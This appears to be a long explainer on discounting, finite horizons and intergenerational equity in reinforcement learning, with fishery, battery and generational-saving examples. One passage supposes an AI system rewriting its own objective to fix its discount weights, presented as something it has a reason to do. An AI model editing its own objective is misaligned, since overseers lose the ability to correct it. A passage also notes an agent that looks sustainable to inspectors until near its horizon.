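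Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra went further in 2003. They proved that no function that assigns each future a single real number can satisfy both equal treatment and strong Pareto, even if the function is discontinuous. To see the conflict, list all the fractions between 0 and 1 as q₁, q₂ and so on. For any number s between 0 and 1, consider the future in which generation n has welfare 1 if q_n is below s and 0 otherwise. Raising one of the generations at 0 to 1 must increase the score, so each s has an interval between the scores before and after the improvement. A larger s puts infinitely many more generations at 1. Equal treatment lets us swap the improved generation with one of these, so by strong Pareto the future for the larger s scores higher than the improved future for the smaller s. The intervals therefore never overlap. But there are uncountably many values of s, and the number line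 can contain only countably many non-overlapping intervals.

This result matters for reinforcement learning, where an objective is normally a single real number. Overtaking has the same problem. *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) proves that no real-valued function preserves the overtaking ranking.

Complete rankings that satisfy both conditions exist if they need not come from a score. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved this in 1980 by extending an incomplete ranking with the Axiom of Choice, which permits infinitely many arbitrary choices without a rule for making them. Zame shows that some such step is unavoidable when each generation's welfare can take any value from 0 to 1. It is impossible to prove or disprove that such a ranking exists from the weaker axioms used in almost all economics and classical analysis. Even with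 the Axiom of Choice, no one can write down a specific ranking and prove that it meets the conditions. Besides equal treatment, Zame's results require only the weak Pareto principle, under which a future is better if every generation is better off.

Luc Lauwers reached a similar result by another route in 2010, showing that any such ranking would yield a non-Ramsey set. This is a collection of infinite sets of whole numbers such that every infinite set of whole numbers has some infinite subsets in the collection and some outside it. Mathematicians treat such a collection as non-constructive. In *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders*, Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) separate the question of whether a ranking can be constructed from Basu and Mitra's question, because a ranking can have a numerical score that nobody can write down.

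Zame also claimed that, under equal treatment, almost all pairs of futures would be tied or unranked. Greinecker and Nielsen refute this in a correction with the same title as Zame's paper, *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, by giving a complete ranking that puts almost all pairs in strict order. Zame's error was to add two measures that cannot always be added, and it does not affect the results on construction.

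### Ways around the results

An explicit score is possible under weaker conditions. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, require one future to score higher than another if no generation is worse off and all but finitely many are better off. They prove that a score that meets this requirement and treats generations equally exists if and only if the set of possible welfare levels contains no subset ordered like the integers, endless in both directions. The whole numbers from 1 upwards meet this condition, as does any finite scale.

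For that whole-number scale, their score first counts the generations at the lowest level, and fewer is better. It moves to the next level only if the counts are equal, and it stops at the first level that occurs infinitely often. This gives extreme priority to the worst off. A future with everyone at 2 ranks above one with a single generation at 1 and all others at 10. The score also ties 1, 10, 1, 10, … with 1 forever, although infinitely many generations are better off in the first.

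*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) instead assigns divergent sums values among the hyperreal numbers, which include infinite and infinitely small quantities. In a system of this kind, a reward of 1 per step for ever could be worth an infinite number ω, and a reward of 2 per step 2ω. Starting the first policy a million steps late would reduce its value to ω − 1,000,000, a loss that does not change the average reward. But if the method ranked every pair and treated generations equally, Zame's theorem would apply to it too, and nobody could write out the whole ranking.

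### What follows for a designer

The theorems concern rankings of all conceivable endless futures, but an agent only has to compare the futures its policies can produce. Blackwell proved that a Blackwell-optimal policy always exists if the agent's model has finitely many states and actions. The designer then does not need a fixed γ, but must accept the large sacrifices described above.

The impossibility disappears if the future is finite. If humanity's last generation comes by some known date, the undiscounted sum is finite, ranks any two futures, treats all generations equally and counts each one's welfare. A commenter on *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics* objected that life will very likely end after a finite time. The author replied that saying life will end by then is different from saying that it does not matter whether it does. So an end date, like extinction risk, belongs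 in the agent's model of the world and not in its objective.

An uncertain end can work in the same way, since a constant extinction risk keeps the expected undiscounted total finite, as in Thorstad's model. Overtaking and Blackwell optimality then agree with the expected total whenever two totals differ. Average reward ranks every policy equally, because a finite expected total averages zero over endless time. But a constant risk is a strong assumption. If there is even a one-in-a-billion chance that good generations continue forever, the expected total is infinite again. The same problem arises in the theory of unbounded utility.

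*Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics* concludes from the impossibility results that discounting is more reasonable than philosophers think, but the results support this only weakly. Discounting violates equal treatment, since it favours the earlier of any two generations, so it is just one of several ways to avoid the impossibility. If the aim is only to keep the sum finite, any γ below 1 will do. At γ = 1 − 10⁻⁹, a life 1,000 steps away keeps 99.9999 per cent of the weight of a life now, so the need for a finite sum gives a designer no reason to choose 0.99 instead.

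## What does an agent with a finite horizon leave behind?

Summing rewards only up to a last step avoids the problems of comparing endless futures, but fish, forests, savings and people remain after that step. Without a terminal reward, the objective gives them no value. If the agent can turn what remains into reward before the end, its best plan is to use everything up. Control engineers call this the end-of-horizon effect.

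### A fishery with a ten-year plan

Suppose an agent manages a fishery that holds 100 tonnes of fish and feeds a community. At the start of each year it catches some of the fish, and the remaining stock grows by 5 per cent before the next year. The community's welfare in a year is the natural logarithm of the catch, so each doubling of the catch adds the same amount of welfare. The agent maximises total welfare over 10 years, without discounting.

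The best plan comes from working backwards. In year ten, any fish left in the water are worth nothing to the agent, so it takes them all. In year nine it has a stock k and chooses a catch x, knowing that it will take everything that remains the year after. It therefore maximises

ln x + ln(1.05(k − x))

The growth factor only adds a constant, ln 1.05, so the best choice with two years left is to take half the stock. By the same reasoning, the agent takes a third with three years left and a tenth with ten years left. Over ten years, the catch starts at 10 tonnes and rises by 5 per cent a year to 15.5 tonnes in year ten, when the agent takes the last of the fish. If the agent had taken 4.76 tonnes a year, the stock would have grown back to 100 tonnes each year, and the community could have eaten that much for ever.

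On the ten-year objective, the depleting plan scores 25.2 and the sustainable one 15.6. The depleting plan catches nothing in year eleven, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an objective with one more year would rank it below every plan that leaves some fish. But an agent with an eleven-year horizon would spread the stock over eleven years, and the fish would run out a year later.

Faster growth doesn't prevent the collapse, because the share the agent takes each year doesn't depend on the growth rate. If the fish doubled every year, the agent would still take the last of them in year ten. The collapse would also happen if welfare were proportional to the catch instead of logarithmic. The agent would then take nothing for nine years and all 155 tonnes in the tenth.

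Emptying the fishery is correct if the community will move away after ten years, just as a player should spend everything by the last turn of a forty-turn game. It is a mistake if people still live there in year eleven. Designers sometimes choose short horizons as a safety measure, and it then matters whether anyone will still depend on what the agent manages after the horizon ends.

### Moving the window forward

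Many planners use a receding horizon, a planning window of fixed length that moves forward with the agent. Each year the fishery agent plans ten years ahead, carries out only the first year's catch, and plans again. Because it always has ten years left, it takes a tenth of the stock each year and never reaches the collapse at the end of its plan.

The stock still shrinks by 5.5 per cent a year, because 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945. In every plan the catch rises for ten years, but the actual catches fall from 10 tonnes to 9.45 and then 8.93. From year fifteen the community eats less than the 4.76 tonnes a year it could have had for ever, and after a century about a third of a tonne of fish is left.

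An agent with a window of T years takes 1/T of the stock, so the stock holds steady or grows only if

(1 − 1/T) × 1.05 ≥ 1

which requires a window of at least 21 years. A discounting agent with no horizon faces a similar condition. Tannira and Bettencourt solve this problem for logarithmic reward and find that the agent takes a share 1−γ of the stock at each step. The stock is then multiplied by 1.05γ each year, so it lasts only if γ is at least 1/1.05, or about 0.952. The effective horizon of that γ is 21 years.

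The two thresholds match because, with logarithmic welfare, the share taken depends only on the current year's share of the objective's total weight. A window of T years weights every year equally, so the current year's share is 1/T. With a discount factor γ, the weights add up to the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), so the current year's share is 1−γ. An undiscounted ten-year window therefore leads to the same catch in every year as an infinite sum with γ = 0.9.

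| Agent | Catch in year 1 (tonnes) | Catch in year 10 | Stock at start of year 11 | Stock at start of year 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year plan, never revised | 10 | 15.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Receding 10-year window, or γ = 0.9 | 10 | 6.0 | 57 | 6 |
| Receding 21-year window, or γ = 0.952 | 4.76 | 4.76 | 100 | 100 |
| Receding 50-year window, or γ = 0.98 | 2 | 2.6 | 133 | 418 |

The more slowly a resource regrows, the longer the window the agent needs. If the resource regrows at 1 per cent a year, the agent needs a window of 101 years or a γ of 0.990. At 0.1 per cent, it needs 1,001 years or 0.999. If the resource doesn't regrow at all, no window is long enough.

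The match fails for other welfare functions. If welfare is proportional to the catch, Tannira and Bettencourt's discounting agent takes everything at once when γ is below 1/1.05 and waits forever when γ is above it. An agent with a receding ten-year window would always plan to take the whole stock in the window's last year, which never comes, so the community would never eat.

### When discounting makes extinction profitable

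The fishery's threshold for γ corresponds to a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, which is also the rate at which the fish population grows. Economists studying endangered species have long compared these two rates. Clark (1973) showed in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* that the most profitable use of a species can be to wipe it out, even for a sole owner with no competitors. An owner can leave the animals to breed or sell them and invest the money. If profit is proportional to the number caught and the money earns more than the animals' highest growth rate, selling every animal brings in more than any lasting harvest. Clark's best-known case is the blue whale, whose population grows slowly compared with the returns on other investments.

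Cropper's *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (1988) examines harvesting when each extra animal caught adds less benefit than the one before. In that case, if the discount rate exceeds the species' growth potential, extinction is optimal only when the initial stock is small, while a large stock may settle at a safe level.

Cropper also proved a less reassuring result about species with a minimum viable population, below which deaths outnumber births. Driving such a species extinct can be optimal for its owner even at a low discount rate, if the stock starts close to the minimum and catching some animals is still profitable once the stock falls below it. Just above the minimum, the population grows so slowly that the owner would wait a very long time for a worthwhile catch, and any positive discount rate makes a distant enough catch nearly worthless. So a low discount rate alone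 does not guarantee that an agent will preserve something already near collapse.

Cropper assumed that people can live without the resource, so the last animals have a finite value. The fishery example uses logarithmic welfare, which makes the last fish infinitely valuable, so a discounting agent with γ = 0.9 keeps shrinking the stock but never exhausts it. After a century, the community would hardly notice the difference between the remaining stock and none.

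Harvesting alone rarely destroys a species. Fraser, Roberts and Brock (2023), in *The economics of species extinction*, explain that the last animals cost more and more to find, so hunters usually stop before killing them all. Extinction more often results from hunting combined with other pressures, such as habitat loss. They also describe a model by Bertram and Quaas in which extinction is never optimal if the objective gives value to the abundance of species in itself. An agent with that objective has a reason to leave animals alive that does not depend on catching them later.

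### Why long plans look sustainable until the end

Lengthening the horizon mostly postpones the depletion. The turnpike theorem, which the economists Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow named in 1958, explains why the depletion is hard to see in advance. Under fairly general conditions, including diminishing returns, the best plans for different horizons all stay near the same steady state most of the time. They leave it only near the end, and the time spent away from it does not grow with the horizon. Similarly, a driver on a long journey joins the motorway early and leaves it near the destination.

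Suppose the fishery fills up, so that growth slows as the stock rises. If the agent leaves z tonnes in the water, the next year's stock is 10√z. The largest catch that can continue for ever is 25 tonnes, taken from a stock of 50, because the 25 tonnes left behind grow back to 50. With logarithmic welfare, no discounting and n years left, the best plan leaves a fraction

(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1)/(2ⁿ − 1)

of the stock. This is almost exactly a half when n is large, a third when n is 2 and zero when n is 1. Starting from 50 tonnes, an agent with a 1,000-year horizon takes about 25 tonnes a year for 995 years. In the last five years it takes 25.5, 26.1, 27.3, 30.2 and 38.8 tonnes, and leaves nothing.

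An inspector who watched this agent for nine centuries could not tell it from an agent that meant to preserve the fishery. The inspector would have to examine its objective or test how it behaves close to its horizon. The objective gives zero weight to the people of year 1,001, just as the ten-year plan gave zero weight to the people of year eleven.

A receding window works much better in this fishery than in the first one. Even with a five-year window, the agent keeps the stock at about 48 tonnes and catches almost 25 tonnes a year indefinitely, because a depleted stock here recovers quickly. In the first fishery, the stock grows at 5 per cent however few fish remain, so it recovers too slowly to make up for a short window.

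### Batteries that end the plan empty

Operators of large batteries routinely face the end-of-horizon effect. A grid battery earns money by charging when electricity is cheap and discharging when it is expensive. It has no planned last day, so *How long is long enough?* (Prat, Lusby and colleagues, 2024) treats the true problem as one with an infinite horizon. Operators usually plan over a moving window instead and carry out only the first part of each plan.

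The basic model that Prat and colleagues use counts only revenue inside the window. Energy left at the end earns nothing, so if prices are positive, the best plan leaves the battery as empty as possible. The operator replans before reaching that point, but planning to end empty can still affect the decisions it carries out. For example, the battery may sell its energy this evening because the plan doesn't count a price spike just outside the window.

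Prat and colleagues give an exact test of whether a window is long enough. The operator solves the problem twice, forcing the battery to end the window at its lowest reachable charge and then at its highest. If the two solutions can have the same charge at the end of the part of the plan that will be carried out, nothing that happens after the window could change the present decision. If they can't, the window is too short, and the gap between the two charges limits how much the operator can lose. In one illustration, the operator carries out 24 periods at a time and uses a window of 36. Different later prices lead to different charges after the first 24 periods, so the window is too short. For some price patterns, no finite window passes the test. Prat and colleagues note that operators often choose the length of the window without giving a reason.

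The first fishery fails this test for every finite window. To end with the largest possible stock, the agent would have to catch nothing, while to end with none, it would catch 10 tonnes in the first year of a ten-year window or 1 tonne in the first year of a hundred-year window. The difference between the first-year catches shrinks as the window grows but never reaches zero. A battery often passes because it is small and keeps reaching its upper and lower limits, so its charge this week has little effect on its charge next month. Resources that accumulate over centuries, such as knowledge or carbon dioxide in the air, don't reset this way, so an agent that manages them can't ignore what comes after its window.

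Planning further ahead also requires forecasts. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) finds that for every type of battery studied, the worse the forecasts, the shorter the best planning window. An operator with poor forecasts still values next month's revenue as much as today's, but plans over a short window because a long plan built on bad forecasts earns less. A designer can likewise give an agent a short planning window without giving it a short-term objective, provided something else in the plan represents the years beyond that window.

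### Giving the remainder a value

The usual way to represent the later years is a terminal reward, also called a terminal value. If the agent in the first fishery adds w × ln(stock left after the window) to its ten-year sum, it takes 1/(n + w) of the stock when n years are left. If w is 11 and the window recedes, it takes 1/21 every year and the stock lasts for ever. If the agent instead plans once for ten years and then stops, the same w leaves 85 tonnes for whoever comes next. Leaving the full 100 tonnes requires a w of about 16.

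In this example, w is the weight the objective gives to everyone who lives after the window. Setting w to 11 counts them as much as 11 more years inside the window. Adding no terminal value is the same as setting w to 0.

Someone has to supply the terminal value, and the agent can't derive it from the ten-year objective. The designer can calculate it from a longer plan, but that plan also ends and needs its own terminal value. The agent can learn it from experience, but standard methods learn discounted values, so the result depends on γ. For a battery, past prices give a reasonable estimate of what stored energy will earn tomorrow. There is no such record of what people in 500 years would pay for a living ocean, and they can't take part in setting the price.

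A terminal constraint sets a minimum for what the agent must leave, so the designer doesn't have to put a value on it. If the fishery agent must end its ten years with 100 tonnes, it catches 3.9 tonnes in year one and 6.0 in year ten, and leaves the stock as large as it found it. But the constraint protects only what the designer has listed, and the agent can still run down everything else. The constraint can also become impossible to meet. If disease cut the stock to 50 tonnes at the start, ten years without fishing would bring it back to only 81, and no plan would meet the constraint. The designer would then have to say how bad each shortfall is, which again means setting a terminal value.

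A random end date also removes the collapse. If the process has a fixed chance of stopping each year, the agent never knows which year is the last, so it never takes everything at once. Under the hazard reading of γ that chance is 1−γ, so with a 10 per cent chance of stopping the agent takes a tenth of the stock each year and the fishery shrinks by 5.5 per cent a year. The stock lasts only if the chance of stopping is below about 4.8 per cent. Unless that chance matches a real risk, the designer has replaced a sudden end with a gradual decline.

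### Time limits in training

Training can introduce a horizon the designer did not intend. Designers usually divide training into episodes and restart the task after a fixed number of steps, so that the agent sees many situations. Standard learning methods add the value of the next situation to the immediate reward, as value iteration does, but count only the immediate reward when the task ends. If the program treats the time limit as the end of the task, the agent learns that nothing of value follows.

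Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 at every step, its discount factor is 0.99, and each episode stops after 100 steps. If the task really continues forever, the correct value is 100. A program that treats the time limit as the end of the task leaves out the value of the next state at one step in every hundred. If the robot can't see the clock, it then learns a value of about 50, as if its discount factor were 0.98.

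When an episode stops only because it has reached a time limit, the training algorithm should still count the estimated value of future rewards. Gymnasium, a widely used toolkit for reinforcement learning, reports the end of a task and the end of the allotted time as separate signals for this reason. If the task does end at the limit, the designer should show the agent how much time is left, so that it can learn to behave differently near the end. Neither change alters the discount factor γ, so an agent that has learned correctly still discounts the future at the rate the designer chose.

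### Losses that fall after the end

A finite horizon can lead an agent to ignore the debts it leaves behind, as well as the resources. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies survival bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among uncertain options and must stop once its budget reaches zero. The agent can't lose more than its budget, so any larger loss falls on someone else.

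One example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's patience. A moderate answer gains 10 points 90 per cent of the time and loses 20 otherwise, for an average gain of 7. A very detailed answer gains 10 points 95 per cent of the time but loses 100 otherwise, for an average gain of 4.5. With 10 points of patience and one round left, the assistant can lose at most 10 with either answer. The average gain is then 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the detailed one, so it chooses the detailed answer. Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 would not change this choice, because the assistant would still lose at most 10. The designer can instead add reward to an action that cannot lead to the harmful outcome, if one exists.

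An agent with more rounds left is more careful, because stopping early would forfeit all the rewards it could still earn. In another example, the agent starts with $1 and chooses each round between a sure $1 and a coin flip that wins or loses $10. The best first move is the coin flip with three rounds to go, but the sure dollar with ten. Jarne Ornia and colleagues point out that a person who cares about a longer period than the agent does can therefore get an agent that gambles when they wanted a cautious one. They estimate how much longer the agent's horizon would have to be before it chose the safer action, and in one of their calculations the switch comes between 100 and 200 steps.

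They also put the coin game to five language models, in an informal test that they do not present as statistical evidence. The three reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, chose the coin flip with three rounds left and the sure dollar with ten. When told to answer quickly, they chose the sure dollar even with three rounds left. The other two models chose the sure dollar throughout. Since the prompt stated the number of rounds and told the models to maximise expected returns, the test measures whether they can find the best move under a given horizon. It gives no evidence about which horizon they would apply to a task that did not state one.

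## Why do some discount rates make agents and generations abandon their own plans?

The fishery agent with a receding ten-year window never carried out its plans, because the window moved each year and the agent made a new plan. The agent with no window and γ = 0.9 took the same catches, but it had planned them from the start.

The second agent is time-consistent, meaning that the plan it judges best today will still be best when the time comes to carry it out. Whether an agent is time-consistent depends on the shape of its discounting, and the same is true of a series of generations that inherit one another's plans.

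### Exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting

Under exponential discounting, the kind used so far, a reward t steps away has weight γᵗ, so each extra step of delay cuts the weight by the same proportion. Under hyperbolic discounting the weight is

1/(1 + kt)

where k is a positive number that sets how impatient the agent is. The discount rate at delay t is k/(1 + kt), which falls as the delay grows. If k is 0.2 per day, the rate is 20 per cent a day at first and about 3 per cent a day after a month. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting uses the weights

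1, βγ, βγ², βγ³, …

with β between 0 and 1. Everything after the present loses a share of its weight at once, and from then on the weights fall at a constant rate. As *Function-coherent gambles* (2025) explains, this separates present bias, which β measures, from long-run patience, which γ measures.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give a standard example of an abandoned plan. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but once the 30 days have passed, they take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. An exponential discounter never switches like this, because it prefers the larger sum whenever its daily discount factor γ is above about 0.91, however far away the two dates are. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.2 values the $100 at $14.30 and the $110 at $15.30 a month ahead, but at $100 and $91.70 on the day the $100 is due. It switches five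 days before that date. A quasi-hyperbolic discounter with β = 0.8 and γ = 1 also switches, because it values the $100 at $80 in advance and at $100 on the day, while it values the $110 at $88 both times.

Most designers want a discount factor to keep total reward finite, and hyperbolic discounting also fails to do this. Its weights shrink so slowly that their sum is infinite, so a reward of 1 per step forever has an infinite total.

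### When plans stay consistent

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether someone who is free to reconsider a spending plan will stick to it if everything turns out as expected. The answer depends on whether he weights consumption by its calendar date or by how far away it is. He may value champagne on 26 September more because it is his birthday, and that extra weight stays the same as the date approaches. If he values it less because it is months away, the weight changes every day.

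Suppose the weight on an outcome depends only on its delay, and let D(t) be the weight on something t years away. In 1956, a planner dividing spending between 1957 and 1958 compares D(1) with D(2). In 1957, the same planner compares D(0) with D(1). The planner is sure to make the same choice both times only if D(2)/D(1) equals D(1)/D(0). To keep every plan, the planner needs all such ratios to be the same number γ, which makes D(t) equal to γᵗ. Exponential discounting is therefore the only kind based purely on delay under which planners always keep their plans. Strotz called it the harmony case. He thought that a person with other weights who doesn't notice the inconsistency will typically become a spendthrift, always planning to save later.

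Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, extend this result to agents whose discounting changes with age. Let d_a(t) be the weight that an agent of age a gives to a reward at step t. The agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each age a, there is a positive constant c_a such that

d_a(t) = c_a × d₁(t) for every t from a onwards

Multiplying all the weights by the same constant doesn't change which policy scores best, so an agent whose weights change only in this way ranks the remaining future as it did at the start. But if the relative weight of two dates changes, there is always a choice between a smaller reward at the earlier date and a larger one at the later date on which the agent disagrees with its younger self.

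This condition allows more than exponential discounting. An agent that gives no weight to anything after a fixed date is time-consistent, because each date keeps the same weight as time passes. A time-consistent agent can also become more far-sighted with age. If the weight on step t is 1/t², an agent at step 100 puts about half its remaining weight on the next 100 steps, and an agent at step 1,000 puts about half on the next 1,000. Neither kind of agent revises its original plan. *Generalised Discount Functions* (2017) simulated agents with exponential, hyperbolic and this kind of power discounting in a simple decision problem, and their behaviour matched the theory.

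A receding window violates the condition, and the result can be worse than a shrinking fishery. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can stop once to collect a reward. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. An agent that looks two steps ahead always sees a larger reward one step later, so it keeps moving on and never collects anything. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 stops at the third step and collects 3/4.

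Lattimore and Hutter also show that small inconsistencies cause limited losses. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an agent discounts at γ = 0.99 but ignores rewards more than a fixed number of steps ahead. Judged by its own initial weights, the agent loses at most about 0.004 out of a possible total of 100 if it looks 1,000 steps ahead, and at most about 23 out of 63 if it looks 100 steps ahead. They add that serious problems seem rare in game-playing programs with a fixed look-ahead, presumably because few games keep offering a larger reward for waiting.

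### Generations that expect their successors to save

The later decision-makers may be different people. Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, studied saving by a line of generations that care about their descendants, but less than about themselves. *Perfect and total altruism* (2008) gives the formula, in which each generation adds to its own welfare the discounted welfare of all later generations, multiplied by one extra factor. This factor plays the same role as β in quasi-hyperbolic discounting, and Phelps and Pollak called the case in which it equals 1 perfect altruism.

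Suppose β is 0.5 and γ is 1, so that each generation gives everyone after it half the weight it gives itself. Each generation can sacrifice 1 to give the next generation 1.5. When generation 1 considers a sacrifice by generation 2, both the loss and the gain fall on later people, so it values the sacrifice at −0.5 + 0.75 = 0.25 and wants it to happen. When generation 2's turn comes, it values the same sacrifice at −1 + 0.75 = −0.25 and refuses. Generation 1 refuses its own sacrifice for the same reason.

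With ten generations, the last of which has nobody to sacrifice for, the possible outcomes compare as follows.

| Who makes the sacrifice | Generation 1's score | Generation 2's score | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Generations 1 to 9 | 1.75 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Generations 2 to 9 | 2 | 1.5 | 4 |

Every generation would rather all generations sacrifice than none, but if each decides for itself, none will. The size of the discount does not explain this. With a constant γ of 0.7, distant descendants would count for far less than half, yet each sacrifice would still be worth 1.05 − 1 = 0.05 to the generation making it, and earlier generations would favor it too.

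According to *Being serious about non-commitment*, the advantage of a constant discount rate is that the first planner can count on all later planners to carry out the plan. That holds if the later planners use the same rate. A constant rate does not make the plan fair to them, since it may give them very little weight.

### Committing, playing a game or rewriting the objective

Strotz saw two rational responses for a person who knows he will break his plans. He can commit himself, either by removing the later option, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast, or by arranging a penalty for using it. Or he can accept the fact that he will deviate as a constraint and choose the best plan among those he will follow.

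Lattimore and Hutter make this second strategy precise by treating the agent at each step as a separate player in a game. In their example, an agent can take a reward of 4 now, or take 1 now and face a further choice: 3 at the next step, or 1 at the next step and 3 at the one after. Its present weights on the three steps are 2, 1 and 2, so the three possible sequences are worth 8, 5 and 9, and the agent would like to follow the last. But at the next step its weights on the remaining two steps will be 3 and 1, and it will choose the immediate 3, then worth 9, over 1 followed by 3, then worth 6. Waiting would therefore lead to the sequence it now values at 5, so the agent should take the 4 now.

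Lattimore and Hutter prove that such a game always has at least one equilibrium, a policy from which no player gains by deviating alone. It may have several, with different results. For the agent that looks two steps ahead, the stopping game has two equilibria. In one the agent stops at once and gets 1/2, and in the other it stops at the second step and gets 2/3. They consider this ambiguity a further reason to avoid inconsistent discounting.

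In the generational example, the outcome depends on whether the line has a known end. With ten generations, generation 9 will refuse whatever happened earlier, so generation 8 cannot influence it by sacrificing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier generation. If nobody knows which generation is the last, each could sacrifice only if all its predecessors did, so that a single refusal would end the practice. Each later generation gains a net 0.5 from the practice, and the generation deciding whether to sacrifice gives that gain half weight. Continuing is therefore worth the sacrifice of 1 to any generation that expects more than four others to follow. Universal refusal is also an equilibrium.

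An AI system might be able to edit its own objective, which people can't do. By Lattimore and Hutter's condition, it would become time-consistent if it permanently attached its present weights to dates. It has a reason to do so, because any later change of weights could only lead it away from the plan it now prefers. A quasi-hyperbolic agent that makes this edit loses its present bias from the next step onwards, because β then applies equally to everything still to come. A hyperbolic agent with k = 0.2 per year discounts the immediate future at 20 per cent a year, and always will unless it edits its objective. If it fixes its weights to dates, that rate falls to about 1 per cent a year after a century and 0.1 per cent after a millennium.

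Commitment and self-modification make plans time-consistent by imposing the first planner's weights, whatever they are, on everyone who comes later. If generation 1 in the table could bind its successors, it would choose the third row, which exempts it and makes generation 2 give up 1 for nothing in return. Total welfare would still be far higher than if nobody sacrificed. In the fishery, however, the people alive in year 11 would be better off if the first planner's commitment failed. An agent that bound itself to its first ten-year plan would leave no fish at the start of that year, while the agent that kept breaking its plans left 57 tonnes.

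### Declining rates without bias

Hyperbolic curves may look like a human weakness, but a planner who starts from constant rates can also arrive at them. The economist Martin Weitzman considered a planner who does not know the right constant rate for the distant future. Suppose it is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 7 per cent a year. The planner should average the weights that the two rates imply, which gives a different result from averaging the rates:

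| Years ahead | Average weight | Constant rate that gives the same weight | Weight at a constant 4 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 4.0 per cent | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 3.6 per cent | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 1.7 per cent | 0.018 |
| 500 | 0.0034 | 1.1 per cent | 0.000000002 |

At long delays, the 7 per cent case contributes almost nothing to the average, so the effective rate approaches the lowest possible rate. A welfare gain 500 years away gets about 1.6 million times as much weight as it would at a constant 4 per cent.

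The hyperbolic formula is an average of this kind. If the possible rates follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the average weight is exactly 1/(1 + kt). *Failure of Smooth Pasting Principle and Nonexistence of Equilibrium Stopping Rules* (2018) restates a theorem by Sergei Bernstein that identifies all the smooth curves that arise this way. These curves include a generalised form of hyperbolic discounting. *UGAE* (Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues, 2023) uses the idea in reinforcement learning by averaging over all values of γ between 0 and 1. Changing the weights on those values gives exponential discounting, hyperbolic discounting and a range of curves in between.

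Economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv studied averages over people instead of possibilities. If half of a population discounts at 1 per cent a year and half at 7 per cent, a planner who weights everyone equally gets the same averages as in the table and will break its own plans. *A New Class of Problems in the Calculus of Variations* (2015) describes more generally how, when the collective rate is not constant, the planner's best plan depends on the date at which it chooses.

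Suppose the planner must choose between a benefit of 100 in year 100 and one of 103 in year 101. Viewed from today, the effective discount rate between those two years is about 1 per cent, so the planner plans to wait for the 103. In year 100 it averages its citizens' preferences again and finds a rate of about 4 per cent for the coming year, so it takes the 100.

A planner who is uncertain about a constant extinction hazard does not reverse its choice. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 1 or 7 per cent a year, and humanity survives for 100 years. Survival that long is about 400 times as likely under the lower hazard, so the planner should now give the 7 per cent case a chance of only about 0.25 per cent. Its expected hazard for the coming year is about 1.01 per cent, the same as it originally expected for that year if humanity survived until then. The expected hazard falls because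 the planner learns from survival, and it had already allowed for this learning in its plan.

Ali (2023) uses this link between unknown hazards and declining rates in *Non-exponential Reward Discounting in Reinforcement Learning*, crediting it to a 1998 paper by P. D. Sozou. He adds that an agent that manages to estimate its hazard can go back to a single γ. But a designer cannot make an agent consistent just by writing 1/(1 + kt) into the objective and measuring t from the present step. With k at 1 per cent a year, the agent would still use 1 per cent for the next year after surviving for 1,000 years, when the evidence would support a hazard of about 0.09 per cent. Because its discounting would ignore that evidence, it would break its plans.

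A change in behaviour over time is also weak evidence of inconsistency. In Tannira and Bettencourt's growing-reward example, the agent switches from waiting to collecting in year 20 only because the reward's growth has slowed, and its plan never changes.

### Combining objectives with different discount factors

Designers often give an agent several objectives and add up the scores. If the objectives have different discount factors, the agent can keep abandoning its own plans, as Pitis (2023) shows in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*. In his example, an agent chooses every day between work and play. Each day of play gives 0.5, discounted at γ = 0.5, and each day of work gives 0.3, discounted at γ = 0.9. Playing for ever scores 1.00 and working for ever scores 3.00. The best plan is to play once and then work for ever, which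 scores 3.20, while playing twice first scores 3.18. So the agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same choice with the same weights, so it plays again. It postpones work in this way every day and scores only 1.00.

Pitis proves that no choice of fixed weights solves the problem in general. He requires the combined preferences to satisfy the axioms of expected utility, be time-consistent, and rank two options equally whenever every separate objective does. The method must also work for any set of objectives and give each of them some influence. No method meets all these requirements if the objectives may have different discount factors. With two such objectives, some pairs of policies will be equally good for the first but not for the second, and on those pairs the combined agent has to discount as the second does. On other pairs it has to discount as the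 first does, and it can't do both.

His remedy is to let the weights depend on the past. At each step the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor, which requires storing one extra number per objective. After a day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on scores 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing one more day first scores 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent goes to work as planned.

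The same arithmetic describes the planner who learns from survival and believes less in the higher hazard each year. That planner has evidence for the change. When the weights belong to people, the remedy reduces the influence of the impatient without any new evidence about what they want. In the population split between 1 and 7 per cent, the 7 per cent group would have about 0.25 per cent of the total weight after 100 years, and the people who held those preferences then would have had no part in the decision.

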